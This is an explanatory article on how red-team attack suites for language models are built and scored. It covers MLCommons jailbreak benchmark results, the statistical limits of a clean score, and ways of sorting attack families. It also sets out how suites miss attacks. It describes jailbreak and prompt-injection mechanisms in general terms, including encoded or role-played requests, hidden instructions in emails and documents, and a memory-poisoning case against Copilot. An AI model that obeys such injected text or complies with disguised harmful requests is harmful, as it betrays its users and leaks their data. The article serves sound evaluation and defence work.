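# Building red-team attack suites for AI systems: attack families, outside review, automated mutation and open submissions

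## What a red-team attack suite is and what its score means

A red team is a group that acts as an adversary to help an organisation find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The name dates from the early 1960s, when American defence planners ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice later spread to computer networks and building security. AI developers now use red teams to look for inputs that make a system do what its safeguards should prevent. A red-team attack suite is a documented collection of such attacks, with rules for running and scoring them, that testers can reuse across systems.

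Suites for language models draw mainly on two types of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse, for example by encoding the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and has access to private data. An outsider sends the company an email with hidden instructions, and if the assistant follows them, it sends the data out.

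### The parts of a suite

Designers of a jailbreak suite start from a list of seed requests, which are harmful requests worded without any trick. For prompt injection, the equivalent is a seed task, the harmful action the attacker wants the assistant to take. The designers then apply attacks to each seed. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, such as disguising a request by encoding it. A variant is one attack within a family, such as encoding the request in a particular code. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

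A toy suite might have 8 families with 5 variants in each, and 20 seed requests. Testers apply each of the 40 variants once to each of the 20 requests, which makes 800 tests.

Real suites have the same structure. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe one from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It has 264 seed requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and twelve attacks, one of which they left out of the count because their judge could not score it properly. They ran the suite on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When they sent the seed requests unaltered, 11.08 percent of the answers broke the safety standard. The figure rose to 18.65 percent with the attacks applied. The attacks therefore account for about 7.6 percentage points, far less than the higher figure alone would suggest.

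Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the models may really be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, the judge may have erred, or the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

An attack success rate also depends on what testers count. If exactly one of the 800 tests in the toy suite succeeds, the success rate is 0.125 percent of tests, 5 percent of the 20 seed requests, or 12.5 percent of the eight families. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published rates usually give the share of requests, and that studies differ widely in how many tries they allow per request. One study compared a method that had 392 tries per request with a method that had one. If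 each independent try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can do by sending 160 plain requests from an earlier study to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each and with no jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also poor seeds, because complying with them would have harmed nobody. Of ten requests that the earlier study filed under prohibited political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. If an attack gets five answers per request, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises testers to send the unchanged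 request five times as well, and to record their stopping rules and the exact version of the judge.

The judge is now often a language model. CSET surveyed 18 tools that can run tests directly against a system and found that more than half use AI judges and none has built-in support for human scoring. Judges can miss successful attacks or raise false alarms, and the balance between these mistakes can differ between tested systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge scores about 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 46 percent and 60 percent, because the judge raises more false alarms on the second system and misses fewer real successes.

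### Suites, exercises and adaptive testing

In a red-team exercise, people investigate one system and change their approach as they learn about it. An attack suite is less flexible, but testers can reproduce its scores, and developers can compare them across systems or across versions of one system.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider adaptability a key advantage of red teaming over fixed benchmarks. A red team can design inputs for the specific system it is testing and look for that system's worst behaviour. But the results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, and some researchers doubt that red teaming is reproducible at all. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team that finds nothing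 has not shown that the risk is low, since flaws often escape notice, especially when testers have little access or time. CSET compares the problem to testing a bank vault with a red team equipped with lockpicks and rope. The bank will learn about its doors, but not about whether a stranger could talk an employee into opening the vault.

Testing can be static or adaptive. In a static suite, the designers fix the attacks before they see the system being tested. In adaptive testing, the attacker changes the attack in response to the system's defences and answers. Human exercises are nearly always adaptive. A suite can also be adaptive if its rules fix the attacker's procedure and budget but leave the wording open. The MLCommons suite is static. Each of its tests consists of one message and one answer, with no second attempt based on the first. Static tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat,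 but they can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

Adaptive testing also changes what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. That one trial may still provide strong evidence. Kaur gives an example, with invented figures, of a campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, assuming that unsafe systems fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable systems on one in 2,000. If the campaign would break 85 percent of acceptable systems instead of 10 percent, its failure lowers the odds by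 only a third. A test's value therefore depends on how much its success rate differs between unsafe and acceptable systems, not just on how high that rate is.

### The rule of three

Now suppose that testers run the toy suite on a new system and none of the 800 tests succeeds. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If each test has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the tests are independent, the chance that all 800 fail is (1 − *p*)^800. The largest *p* that remains plausible, by the usual 95 percent convention, is the one that would produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

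(1 − *p*)^800 = 0.05

800 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/800 ≈ 0.4 percent

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The general result, known as the rule of three, is that if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 0.4 percent, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

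In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no harms, readers should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. In an attack suite, that thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge recognises only 80 percent of real successes, the toy suite's bound rises from 0.375 percent to about 0.47 percent.

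A much larger problem is that the calculation holds only if the tests are independent and are drawn at random from the attacks that matter, and the toy suite meets neither condition.

The tests are not independent because each family contributes 100 of them, all built on one mechanism. A system that has learned to refuse encoded requests may well refuse all 100. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests in a cluster and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Treating each family of the toy suite as a cluster gives these rough figures:

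| Agreement within a family (ρ) | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 402 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 4% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reporting. The direction of the correction is still clear enough, since even mild agreement within families makes the bound ten times weaker.

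Random drawing is a harder problem because more data does not solve it. Designers choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random from everything an attacker might try. If real attackers used a ninth family, absent from the toy suite, in a fifth of their attempts and it always worked, one real attempt in five would succeed while the suite still scored 0 out of 800. Testing ten times as many variants of the original eight families would leave the score at zero. The suite's coverage, meaning the share of a stated list of attack families that it tests, would be 100 percent if the list were the designers' own. The ninth family is a blind spot, a kind of successful attack that no test in the suite represents.

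Kaur notes that a clean result on prompts from one distribution sets no limit on the rate of harm in another unless something links the two. It is hard to say how far apart the two are in practice. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and attack prompts ought to differ from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

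### Three readings of a clean score

People may take a score of 0 out of 800 to mean that no known weakness has returned, that the system meets a minimum standard, or that the system is secure. The score supports these claims to very different degrees.

The claim that no known weakness has returned needs the fewest assumptions, and none about what other attacks exist. Each attack must have worked before, on this system or a predecessor, and testers must repeat it under the original conditions with a judge that would still recognise success. They must also repeat it enough times, since language models do not always give the same answer twice. If a variant has regained a one-in-ten chance of success, all 20 attempts with it will still fail about 12 percent of the time, even if the attempts are independent.

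A minimum standard might be that fewer than 1 percent of attempts from an agreed list succeed. Somebody must fix the list and the threshold in advance, and every developer must face the same number of tries and the same judge. The developer must not have trained the system on the tests, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. The sample must also be large enough. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs 299 independent attempts with no successes to keep the chance of passing a system with a true attack success rate of 1 percent below one in twenty, and about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1 percent. The toy suite meets the lower requirement only if its tests are close to independent. With the 73 effective tests in the table, it meets neither. A system that passes has met the standard only for the attacks on the list.

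Concluding that the system is secure requires assuming that the 800 tests represent every attack a real adversary might use, including attacks not yet invented. It also requires assuming that adversaries pick attacks at random, when in fact they search for one that works and keep using it. Kaur separates whether any method can make a system produce a harmful output from how often the system does so. A clean score barely changes the odds that such a method exists, however many tests were run, while a single harmful answer that testers can reproduce comes close to proving that one does.

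## How attack families are chosen

The toy suite missed the ninth attack family because its designers had not listed it. The meaning of a clean score therefore depends on how designers draw up their list. They must decide where one family ends and the next begins, and where to look for candidate attacks.

An attack can be treated as a transformation that turns a seed request into the message the attacker sends. A family is then a set of transformations with a written rule for which attacks belong to it. Two attacks that use different codes belong to one family if the rule covers any request rewritten in a form the model has to decode, but to two families if the rule names a particular code. The attacks themselves don't determine which rule is right, so designers have to choose, and their choice affects how many families there are to cover. The same suite can cover all of eight broad families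 while missing most of fifty narrow ones.

### Four ways to draw the borders

Many researchers sort their tests by the harm an attacker seeks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers on red teaming, found lists of harms ranging from five broad areas to 61 specific types, often with overlapping categories. Sorting by harm shows what harm a failure could cause, but it classifies the seed request and ignores the transformation applied to it. A developer who learns that a system can be made to help with fraud still does not know whether to defend against encoded text, role-play or something else.

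Sorting by mechanism means grouping attacks by what the attacker does to the prompt, such as encoding the request or placing it in a story. MLCommons sorts attacks this way, as do Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues in *Guarding the Guardrails*, which criticises existing lists for emphasising risks over techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families and MLCommons has four, so sorting by mechanism can still produce different lists.

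Lin and colleagues prefer to sort attacks by the model ability that the attacker exploits, and they distinguish four areas:

- completion, the tendency to continue a text in the way it began;
- instruction following, which models learn in later training;
- generalisation, which includes reasoning and the use of many languages;
- direct manipulation of the model's parameters, activations or settings.

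They consider this classification more fundamental than others and easier to extend to images and other media.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, sort attacks by the defence each is meant to get past. They assume that a system checks both the user's message and its own answer, and that each check can look for either particular words or harmful intent. This gives four checkpoints, and each attack technique in their study targets one.

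Suppose an attacker wants help with fraud, writes the request in a simple code, and asks the model to decode it and answer. The four schemes classify this attack as follows:

| Border drawn by | Family of the attack | A change that would move it to another family |
|---|---|---|
| Harm sought | Fraud | Asking for hate speech instead |
| Mechanism of the prompt | Encoding | Putting the request in a role-play, without the code |
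| Model ability exploited | Generalisation | Giving the model a half-finished text to continue |
| Stage of defence tested | Word check on the input | Claiming a research purpose in plain language |

If the attacker also asks for an encoded answer, the mechanism is still encoding. But the attack now also tests a check on the output, so it fits two of Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's checkpoints.

Sorting a suite mainly by attack mechanism has a practical advantage, because an annotator can usually identify the mechanism from the prompt. Sorting by the ability an attack exploits requires inferences about the model, and sorting by stage of defence requires inferences about the system's design, which commercial developers rarely publish and may change with the next release.

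The results of MLCommons' version 1.0 suggest recording both the mechanism of each attack and the kind of harm it targets. Maple and colleagues report that the share of unsafe answers under attack ranged from 14.8 to 22.7 percent across eleven kinds of harm, and from 12.0 to 35.7 percent across attack categories. The figures for attack categories come from only eleven attacks in seven categories, so one unusually strong attack could account for much of the spread. The effect of the attacks also varied widely by kind of harm, with the share of unsafe answers rising by 15.1 percentage points for violent crimes and falling by 2.6 points for sexual content.

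### How MLCommons drew up its list

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.7 of the MLCommons project, published in February 2026. This version is a method for building and maintaining a list of attack families, and MLCommons stresses that it is not a benchmark release.

The method responds to weaknesses in version 0.5, which used widely known public attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes those attacks in three groups: templates, encodings and optimisation, in which a program searches for effective wording. The groups can overlap because a template is a kind of wording and optimisation is a way of finding wording, so a template that a program has optimised fits both.

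In version 0.7, Maple and colleagues object that users of the earlier suite could not tell which mechanisms a system resisted. They add that well-known styles such as role-play tend to crowd out less visible attacks, and that a score can change just because the mix of attacks has changed. The rates from version 1.0 illustrate the possible size of this effect. If four-fifths of a suite were role-play and template attacks, at 35.7 percent, and one-fifth came from the weakest category, at 12.0 percent, the overall rate would be 31 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be 17 percent for the same systems.

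They also compared their classification of prompt attacks with eight earlier ones, using six requirements. Theirs met all six, and none of the others met more than three. The requirements are sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence that their classification is the best, because they wrote the requirements themselves.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Include only attacks that use a single prompt | Testers cannot separate weak resistance to prompts from poisoned training data or insecure tools |
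| Divide first by mechanism | Attacks that work differently share a label, which hides the defence that failed |
| Give each attack exactly one place | The same attack counts twice and inflates coverage |
| Use one criterion for each division | A new attack fits several branches |
| Tie every category to prompts that testers can run | A category remains an abstract idea |
| Cover the major kinds of bypass | The suite consists mostly of familiar styles |

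**Collecting attacks.** Maple and colleagues first decided to base every division in their list on how the attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model break its rules. They then searched four academic databases for work in English from 2015 to 2025. They added curated collections on GitHub because practitioners had shared several important techniques before formal publication. They classified reusable techniques rather than individual prompts.

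**Drafting from the top.** They drafted a tree with four main branches, using earlier classifications and practitioners' knowledge:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, for example through altered spelling or paraphrase.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers are open attempts to override the rules, by command or by role-play.
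- Composition and ordering covers attacks that depend on how the attacker arranges the parts of a message.

The finished tree divides these branches into eight categories, and the categories into seventeen leaves, its narrowest groups. MLCommons uses the word "family" only for the four branches, but each category and leaf also groups attacks by a common mechanism.

Maple and colleagues then refined the draft tree from the bottom up by placing every attack they had collected in it. They looked for attacks that fitted two leaves or none, and for leaves that were turning into catch-alls. They tried to fix each problem by tightening a definition before they split or merged anything. After each change, they placed the whole collection again. They also went back to the top of the tree to check whether an obvious kind of manipulation was missing, and repeated the cycle.

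Work on the tree of attack families ends when a full cycle produces no new branch, split or merger. By then, each leaf must describe a different mechanism and have a real example, and each collected attack must have exactly one place. Maple and colleagues also apply softer tests, such as whether the tree is small enough to use and whether its distinctions make sense to practitioners.

Meeting these conditions shows that the tree fits the attacks in the collection, but not that it fits others. The fit also comes partly from how the collection was selected. Maple and colleagues excluded studies with too little detail to be placed unambiguously, and they set aside prompts that combine techniques when none clearly dominates. These exclusions make it less impressive that every remaining attack has a single place in the tree.

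The tree's perturbation branch also conflicts with the rule that annotators place an attack using only what they can observe in the prompt. The branch separates edits made by hand for one request from edits designed for reuse, often with automated tools. Paraphrases appear in both groups, so an annotator who receives a single paraphrased request cannot tell which group it belongs in without knowing how it was written. MLCommons records the origin of its own attacks, so the problem arises mainly when an outsider submits a prompt without that information.

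If a new attack fits no branch of the tree and better definitions do not help, Maple and colleagues describe what is new about it and propose a branch. A hypothetical example is a branch for attacks that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in. They then search for other attacks that use the same trick, add the branch temporarily and reclassify the whole collection. They keep the branch only if it explains more than the old tree did and still describes a way of manipulating the prompt. Otherwise they remove it or merge it into an existing one. This prevents unnecessary branches, but when an attack is the first of its kind, there are no similar attacks to help justify a new branch.

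Each mechanism allows a vast number of prompts, so Maple and colleagues sort mechanisms into three tiers to select attacks for the suite. Tier 1 supplies the attacks used for the scores MLCommons reports. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion. In early releases, experts still help choose the variants within a mechanism, but the goal is to have a more formal procedure later.

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues made part of that choice by experiment. They tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 development requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. This avoids testing a family with a weak example, but the chosen variants may work better on those three models than on others. One of the three was also among the eight systems in the final test, so its result may be biased, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge.

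The twelve attacks in version 1.0 cover all eight categories but at most twelve of the seventeen leaves, since each attack belongs to one leaf. The judge could not score one attack, the only one in the content framing and deception category, so the published results cover seven categories.

Version 0.7 kept version 0.5's harm categories and its comparison of plain requests with attacked ones. It replaced the three loose groups with a tree and written rules for placing attacks in it. Maple and colleagues reported no new results with version 0.7 because they had not yet analysed how the judge's reliability varied between kinds of attack.

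Version 0.7 openly excludes multi-turn conversations, prompt injection through documents or tools, and attacks across languages. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with its sixth requirement, whose description lists translation as a major kind of bypass. The choice of scheme also affects where a translated request belongs. Lin and colleagues would place it near an encoded request, because both rely on generalisation, while version 0.7 has no place for it.

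### Where candidate attacks come from

Designers can take attacks from published papers, real-world use, threat models or experts' imagination. Each source leaves out different attacks.

Papers provide the most detail. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. But researchers tend to publish attacks that work and are easy to test. MLCommons adds to this bias by prioritizing studies with quantitative evidence of success or reproducible materials, although a suite does need attacks that can be reproduced.

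Researchers study some kinds of attack much more than others. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers and built a tree with 507 leaves. About 74 percent of the leaves concern ways around a model's safety training, and only 5 percent concern disruption of a service. Between late 2023 and early 2026, attacks on safety training fell from 92 to 74 percent of the distinct attacks in the papers, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5 to 16 percent. A list drawn from older papers will therefore be out of date. The prevalence figure MLCommons gives for each mechanism in its tree is that mechanism's share of the evidence used to build the tree, so it may be a poor guide to what attackers do most.

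Attacks seen in use are better evidence of what people try, but designers see only those that someone notices and reports. MLCommons admits an attack from outside its literature search if its security group agrees that the attack has become prominent. The group looks for substantial press coverage, rapid uptake among practitioners, or interest from bodies that set benchmarks or standards. This lets urgent cases in quickly, but it favours the publicised styles that Maple and colleagues complain about and can miss working methods that attackers keep private.

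Reports from outsiders can still reveal gaps. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for AI attacks, and its *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that a year of sorting submissions exposed gaps in its scoring system. The system began with four scoring modules, and 0DIN added seven scoring attributes for harms it had missed. Because these additions concern harms, they do not show whether 0DIN's list of attack mechanisms was complete. People who submit attacks for a bounty may also concentrate on whatever the programme rewards.

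A threat model describes what an attacker might want and which parts of a system the attacker can reach. Designers can use one to derive attacks that nobody has published. In Iyer and colleagues' tree, 106 leaves have no example in the 932 papers. The researchers added them from the wider security literature or by reasoning from threat models, including one for instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. But designers will miss whatever their description of the system omits. Iyer and colleagues started from STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of security threat, and dropped two that they judged irrelevant to attacks on a model in use. If that judgment is wrong, their scheme has no row for the attacks they left out, so the mistake would not show.

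MLCommons requires a real example for every leaf, so most of those 106 leaves would have to be left out until somebody documented an attack for them. Empty leaves are useless for scoring a system, but they help designers notice what they have not tested.

Experts can also invent attacks to fill a gap. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju designed 13 techniques by adapting known patterns, each for one of their four checkpoints, so every part of their scheme has tests. But experts who invent attacks to fit a scheme are unlikely to discover that it lacks a category. MLCommons avoids this problem by inventing no attacks, but it can then test only what others have already found.

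Using all four sources has limited benefit because researchers, journalists and security experts read one another's work, so an attack that turns up in three sources may have a single origin. Designers can spot shared origins more easily if they record where they first found each family.

### An attack with two mechanisms

The rule that each attack belongs to one family is easy to apply to an encoded request or a role-play, but harder to apply to an encoded request inside a role-play. Maple and colleagues tell annotators to classify by the dominant mechanism, and version 0.7 leaves out prompts in which neither mechanism clearly dominates.

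Testers could look for the dominant mechanism by trying each part alone. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Version of the request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 5% |
| Role-play only | 30% | 8% |
| Encoding only | 7% | 9% |
| Both | 33% | 60% |

On system A, role-play accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, so designers lose little by filing the attack under role-play. On system B, neither part is very effective alone, but the combination is dangerous. If designers file the attack under role-play, its developer may spend time strengthening a defence that already works. If they leave the attack out, the suite loses the most successful attack in the table.

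The dominant mechanism can also depend on the system. In the example, one model may be unable to decode the message, while another decodes it easily but fails to recognise the harm. Labels that changed from system to system would defeat the purpose of a fixed list. MLCommons avoids this by having annotators judge the dominant mechanism from the prompt, but the label then may not explain why the attack worked.

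Designers can give each attack one main label for counting and additional tags for its other mechanisms. This is more manageable than giving every combination its own leaf, since seventeen leaves can form 136 pairs alone. The attack then counts once in the overall score, and analysts can still find every attack that includes, for example, encoding. If no mechanism dominates, the main label can be "combination". The stopping rules in version 0.7 leave some room for this, since they allow several labels in branches where designers have planned for them.

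### What strict categories gain and lose

The best argument for a strict classification is that researchers give the same attack many different names. Iyer and colleagues found one attack, an automated search for strings that make a model comply, under 29 names in 376 papers. By merging aliases and duplicates, they reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct ones. A designer who counted names would greatly overestimate a suite's variety.

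Clear categories also let an outside reviewer check what a suite covers. Iyer and colleagues crossed four attack targets with six techniques to make a grid of 24 cells, then placed three well-known benchmarks in it. Together the benchmarks covered at most six cells, and none tested attacks that disrupt a service. A reviewer could not have found these gaps by reading three lists of prompts, each with its own labels.

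Even with written rules, people sometimes classify the same attack differently. In Iyer and colleagues' study, two people independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same cell of the grid 86 percent of the time. For the much narrower leaves, their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The MLCommons tree has far fewer leaves and should be easier to use, but this result is still a reason to measure agreement.

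Strict categories may lead designers to drop an attack that fits none of them or force it into the wrong one. Version 0.7, for example, sets aside prompts without a dominant mechanism. Iyer and colleagues' tree has a milder form of the second problem. Sixty of its leaves each hold ten or more distinct techniques, and one leaf for altered images holds 126. Designers could test one of those 126 techniques and report that they had covered the leaf.

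In Version 1.0, when an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced it with one from a different attack in the same category. This kept the categories balanced but treated the attacks within each category as interchangeable. If the original attack was hard to generate but dangerous when it worked, the replacement could hide a weakness.

On balance, strict categories are better, provided that designers use them to count attacks and not to decide which attacks to run. Attacks that fit no category can go on a separate list. Testers would still run them and report the results, but leave them out of the rates for individual families. Designers should also publish the length of that list, because its growth is a sign that the categories no longer fit.

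## How a suite comes to reflect its designers' expectations

A separate list for attacks that fit no category helps only with attacks that somebody has already noticed, and what designers notice depends on what they expect. Their expectations also affect the list of families, the variants within each family, the seed requests, the test environment and the powers it gives the attacker, and the judge.

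### Five places where expectations enter

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, compared the attack families in nine public test sets for prompt injection. They used nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injected instruction and whether it tries to change what the assistant remembers. In most of the sets, most attacks were a single visible instruction in plain language, with no conditions and no lasting effect on the assistant. Real attacks vary more. In one of six documented cases they describe, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to store a harmful instruction in its memory, where it influenced later conversations. A suite of one-off attacks doesn't test for such lasting effects. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies the same gap in AgentDojo, a widely used suite in which an AI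 assistant carries out simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks.

A suite can include an attack family and still have unconvincing variants of it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers five suites, and all five use template attacks, which designers write once and insert into many tasks. The designers of an invoice test might paste the same abrupt command into every invoice, while a real attacker might word it as one of the payment terms. Adding variants does not necessarily help. One collection that Chang and colleagues examined has 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios.

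Designers of seed requests often expect a harmful request to sound harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, often repeated phrases such as "without getting caught" and that more than 45 percent of its requests were near-duplicates. People with harmful aims have good reason to avoid such phrases. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language but kept the aim of each request, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent. Some of that rise may be spurious, because a language model judged the answers and the rewording sometimes changed a request's setting as well as its tone. But the rise is large enough to suggest that the original set mostly measured how models react to alarming words.

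The test environment determines which kinds of damage can occur. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), part of the American standards agency NIST, published experiments with the AgentDojo suite. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the suite had no test of whether an attacker could make the assistant download and run a malicious program. The institute's staff had to give the assistant command-line access to a simulated computer before they could add one. They also added tests for mass data theft and personalised phishing emails. Attacks frequently succeeded in all three areas.

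Designers also decide how many attempts an attacker gets and how long the conversation can be. AgentDojo allows one attempt per attack. When the institute's staff made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-team datasets, and 19 of them worked only with single messages.

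Wrong expectations about the attacker can also make a system look worse than it is. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the Agent Security Bench suite forced the attacker's tools into the set the assistant would use, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the assistant choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70 percent to 9.25 percent.

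Finally, a judge may detect only the failures that its designers anticipated. Four of the five suites in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks, such as whether a certain text or action appears. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaPI* that exact matching can miss a leak of private information if the assistant paraphrases the information. Some of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees described answers that began with a refusal but then provided the harmful material. A judge that checks for a refusal in the first sentence would score such an answer as safe.

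### The argument against trusting a good score

These examples support a general argument with three premises:

1. A suite contains only attacks that its makers imagined or found in print.
2. The builders of the defence designed it to stop much the same attacks.
3. Real attackers do not limit themselves to those attacks.

Therefore, a good score overstates the protection that the defence provides.

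If the premises are true, the conclusion is likely but not certain. A defence might work just as well against attacks that nobody had in mind, for example because it limits what an assistant can do regardless of what it reads. The premise about shared attacks gives a reason to expect otherwise, since builders tend to adjust a defence until it stops whatever they test it with. The premises can also hold to different degrees, so in practice it matters how much a score overstates protection, and against which attackers.

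### Whether suites contain only what their makers knew

For a static suite, this premise is true almost by definition, because somebody had to write or collect every attack. The more useful question is how far designers try to look beyond what they know. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it:

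| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Confirmed risks that testers already monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that testers anticipate but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Risks that other research has documented but safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of the risks they did not cover. Nobody can write a test for a risk they haven't foreseen, so the designers of the two benchmarks in the last row used open-ended methods, such as letting several AI agents interact and observing what went wrong. There are only two such benchmarks, which shows how rarely designers build in a search for unforeseen risks. The review covers all kinds of safety benchmark and counts each one equally, however widely people use it.

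Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain the pattern. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, some because there were few available and some because they wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier work. They usually adopted the original makers' definitions of harm too. One interviewee concentrated on requests about illegal activity, which seemed to them the most important and straightforward kind, and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Another considered a dataset representative because it covered every category in a published list of risks, which assumes that the list is complete. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

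All the interviewees had a background in computing, 15 were doctoral students, and only three came from industry. The study is therefore better evidence about public datasets than about the private suites of large developers. But developers who start from public datasets can inherit the same assumptions.

One objection is that programs can now generate attacks that nobody imagined, and there is good evidence that they can. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search against a defence without giving the search program information about how the defence worked. The resulting attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time, and some exploited a weakness that the program had found by chance.

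Generators make a suite less dependent on its designers' expectations, but mainly by adding variants. People still have to supply the goals, the environment and the judge. Chang and colleagues took 40 attack cases from AgentDojo, none of which succeeded against a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A language model then rewrote each case to combine three properties that are rare in existing suites, and 17.5 percent of the new cases succeeded. By the rule of three, the original result of 0 out of 40 would have suggested a true success rate of at most about 7.5 percent. But Chang and colleagues had already defined the three properties themselves, and they chose ones that the existing environment could support. They left out attacks on the assistant's memory, for example, which would have required a different environment.

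MetaPI, Wang and colleagues' toolkit for turning ordinary tests of AI assistants into prompt-injection tests, goes further by also generating the attacker's goals. It discards any goal without a clear condition for success, so it cannot keep an attack whose harm would be hard for a judge to recognise. It also follows its designers' rule about what counts as an attack. A false claim of expertise in a job applicant's CV is treated as ordinary dishonesty and left out of the test, but an instruction to hire the applicant is an attack. The rule is reasonable, since an assistant cannot check every claim it reads, but it is still an expectation that people put into the generator.

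Generators can also be worse than people at finding attacks. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The humans had an advantage, because there were many of them and one success by anyone was enough. Still, a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses that people found.

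### Whether defences and suites share their attacks

Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied are either models trained on examples of published attacks or filters trained to tell known attacks from ordinary text. Researchers often test such defences on fixed sets of older attacks. Even if the training examples and the tests share no prompts, they may rely on the same mechanisms. Nasr and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to fit a defence too closely to known attacks.

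The connection is weaker for defences that do not depend on recognising attacks. CaMeL, for example, plans a task separately from the untrusted text that the assistant reads and enforces rules about which actions the assistant may take. Unfamiliar wording should affect such a system less, although an attack can still succeed if it does harm through permitted actions.

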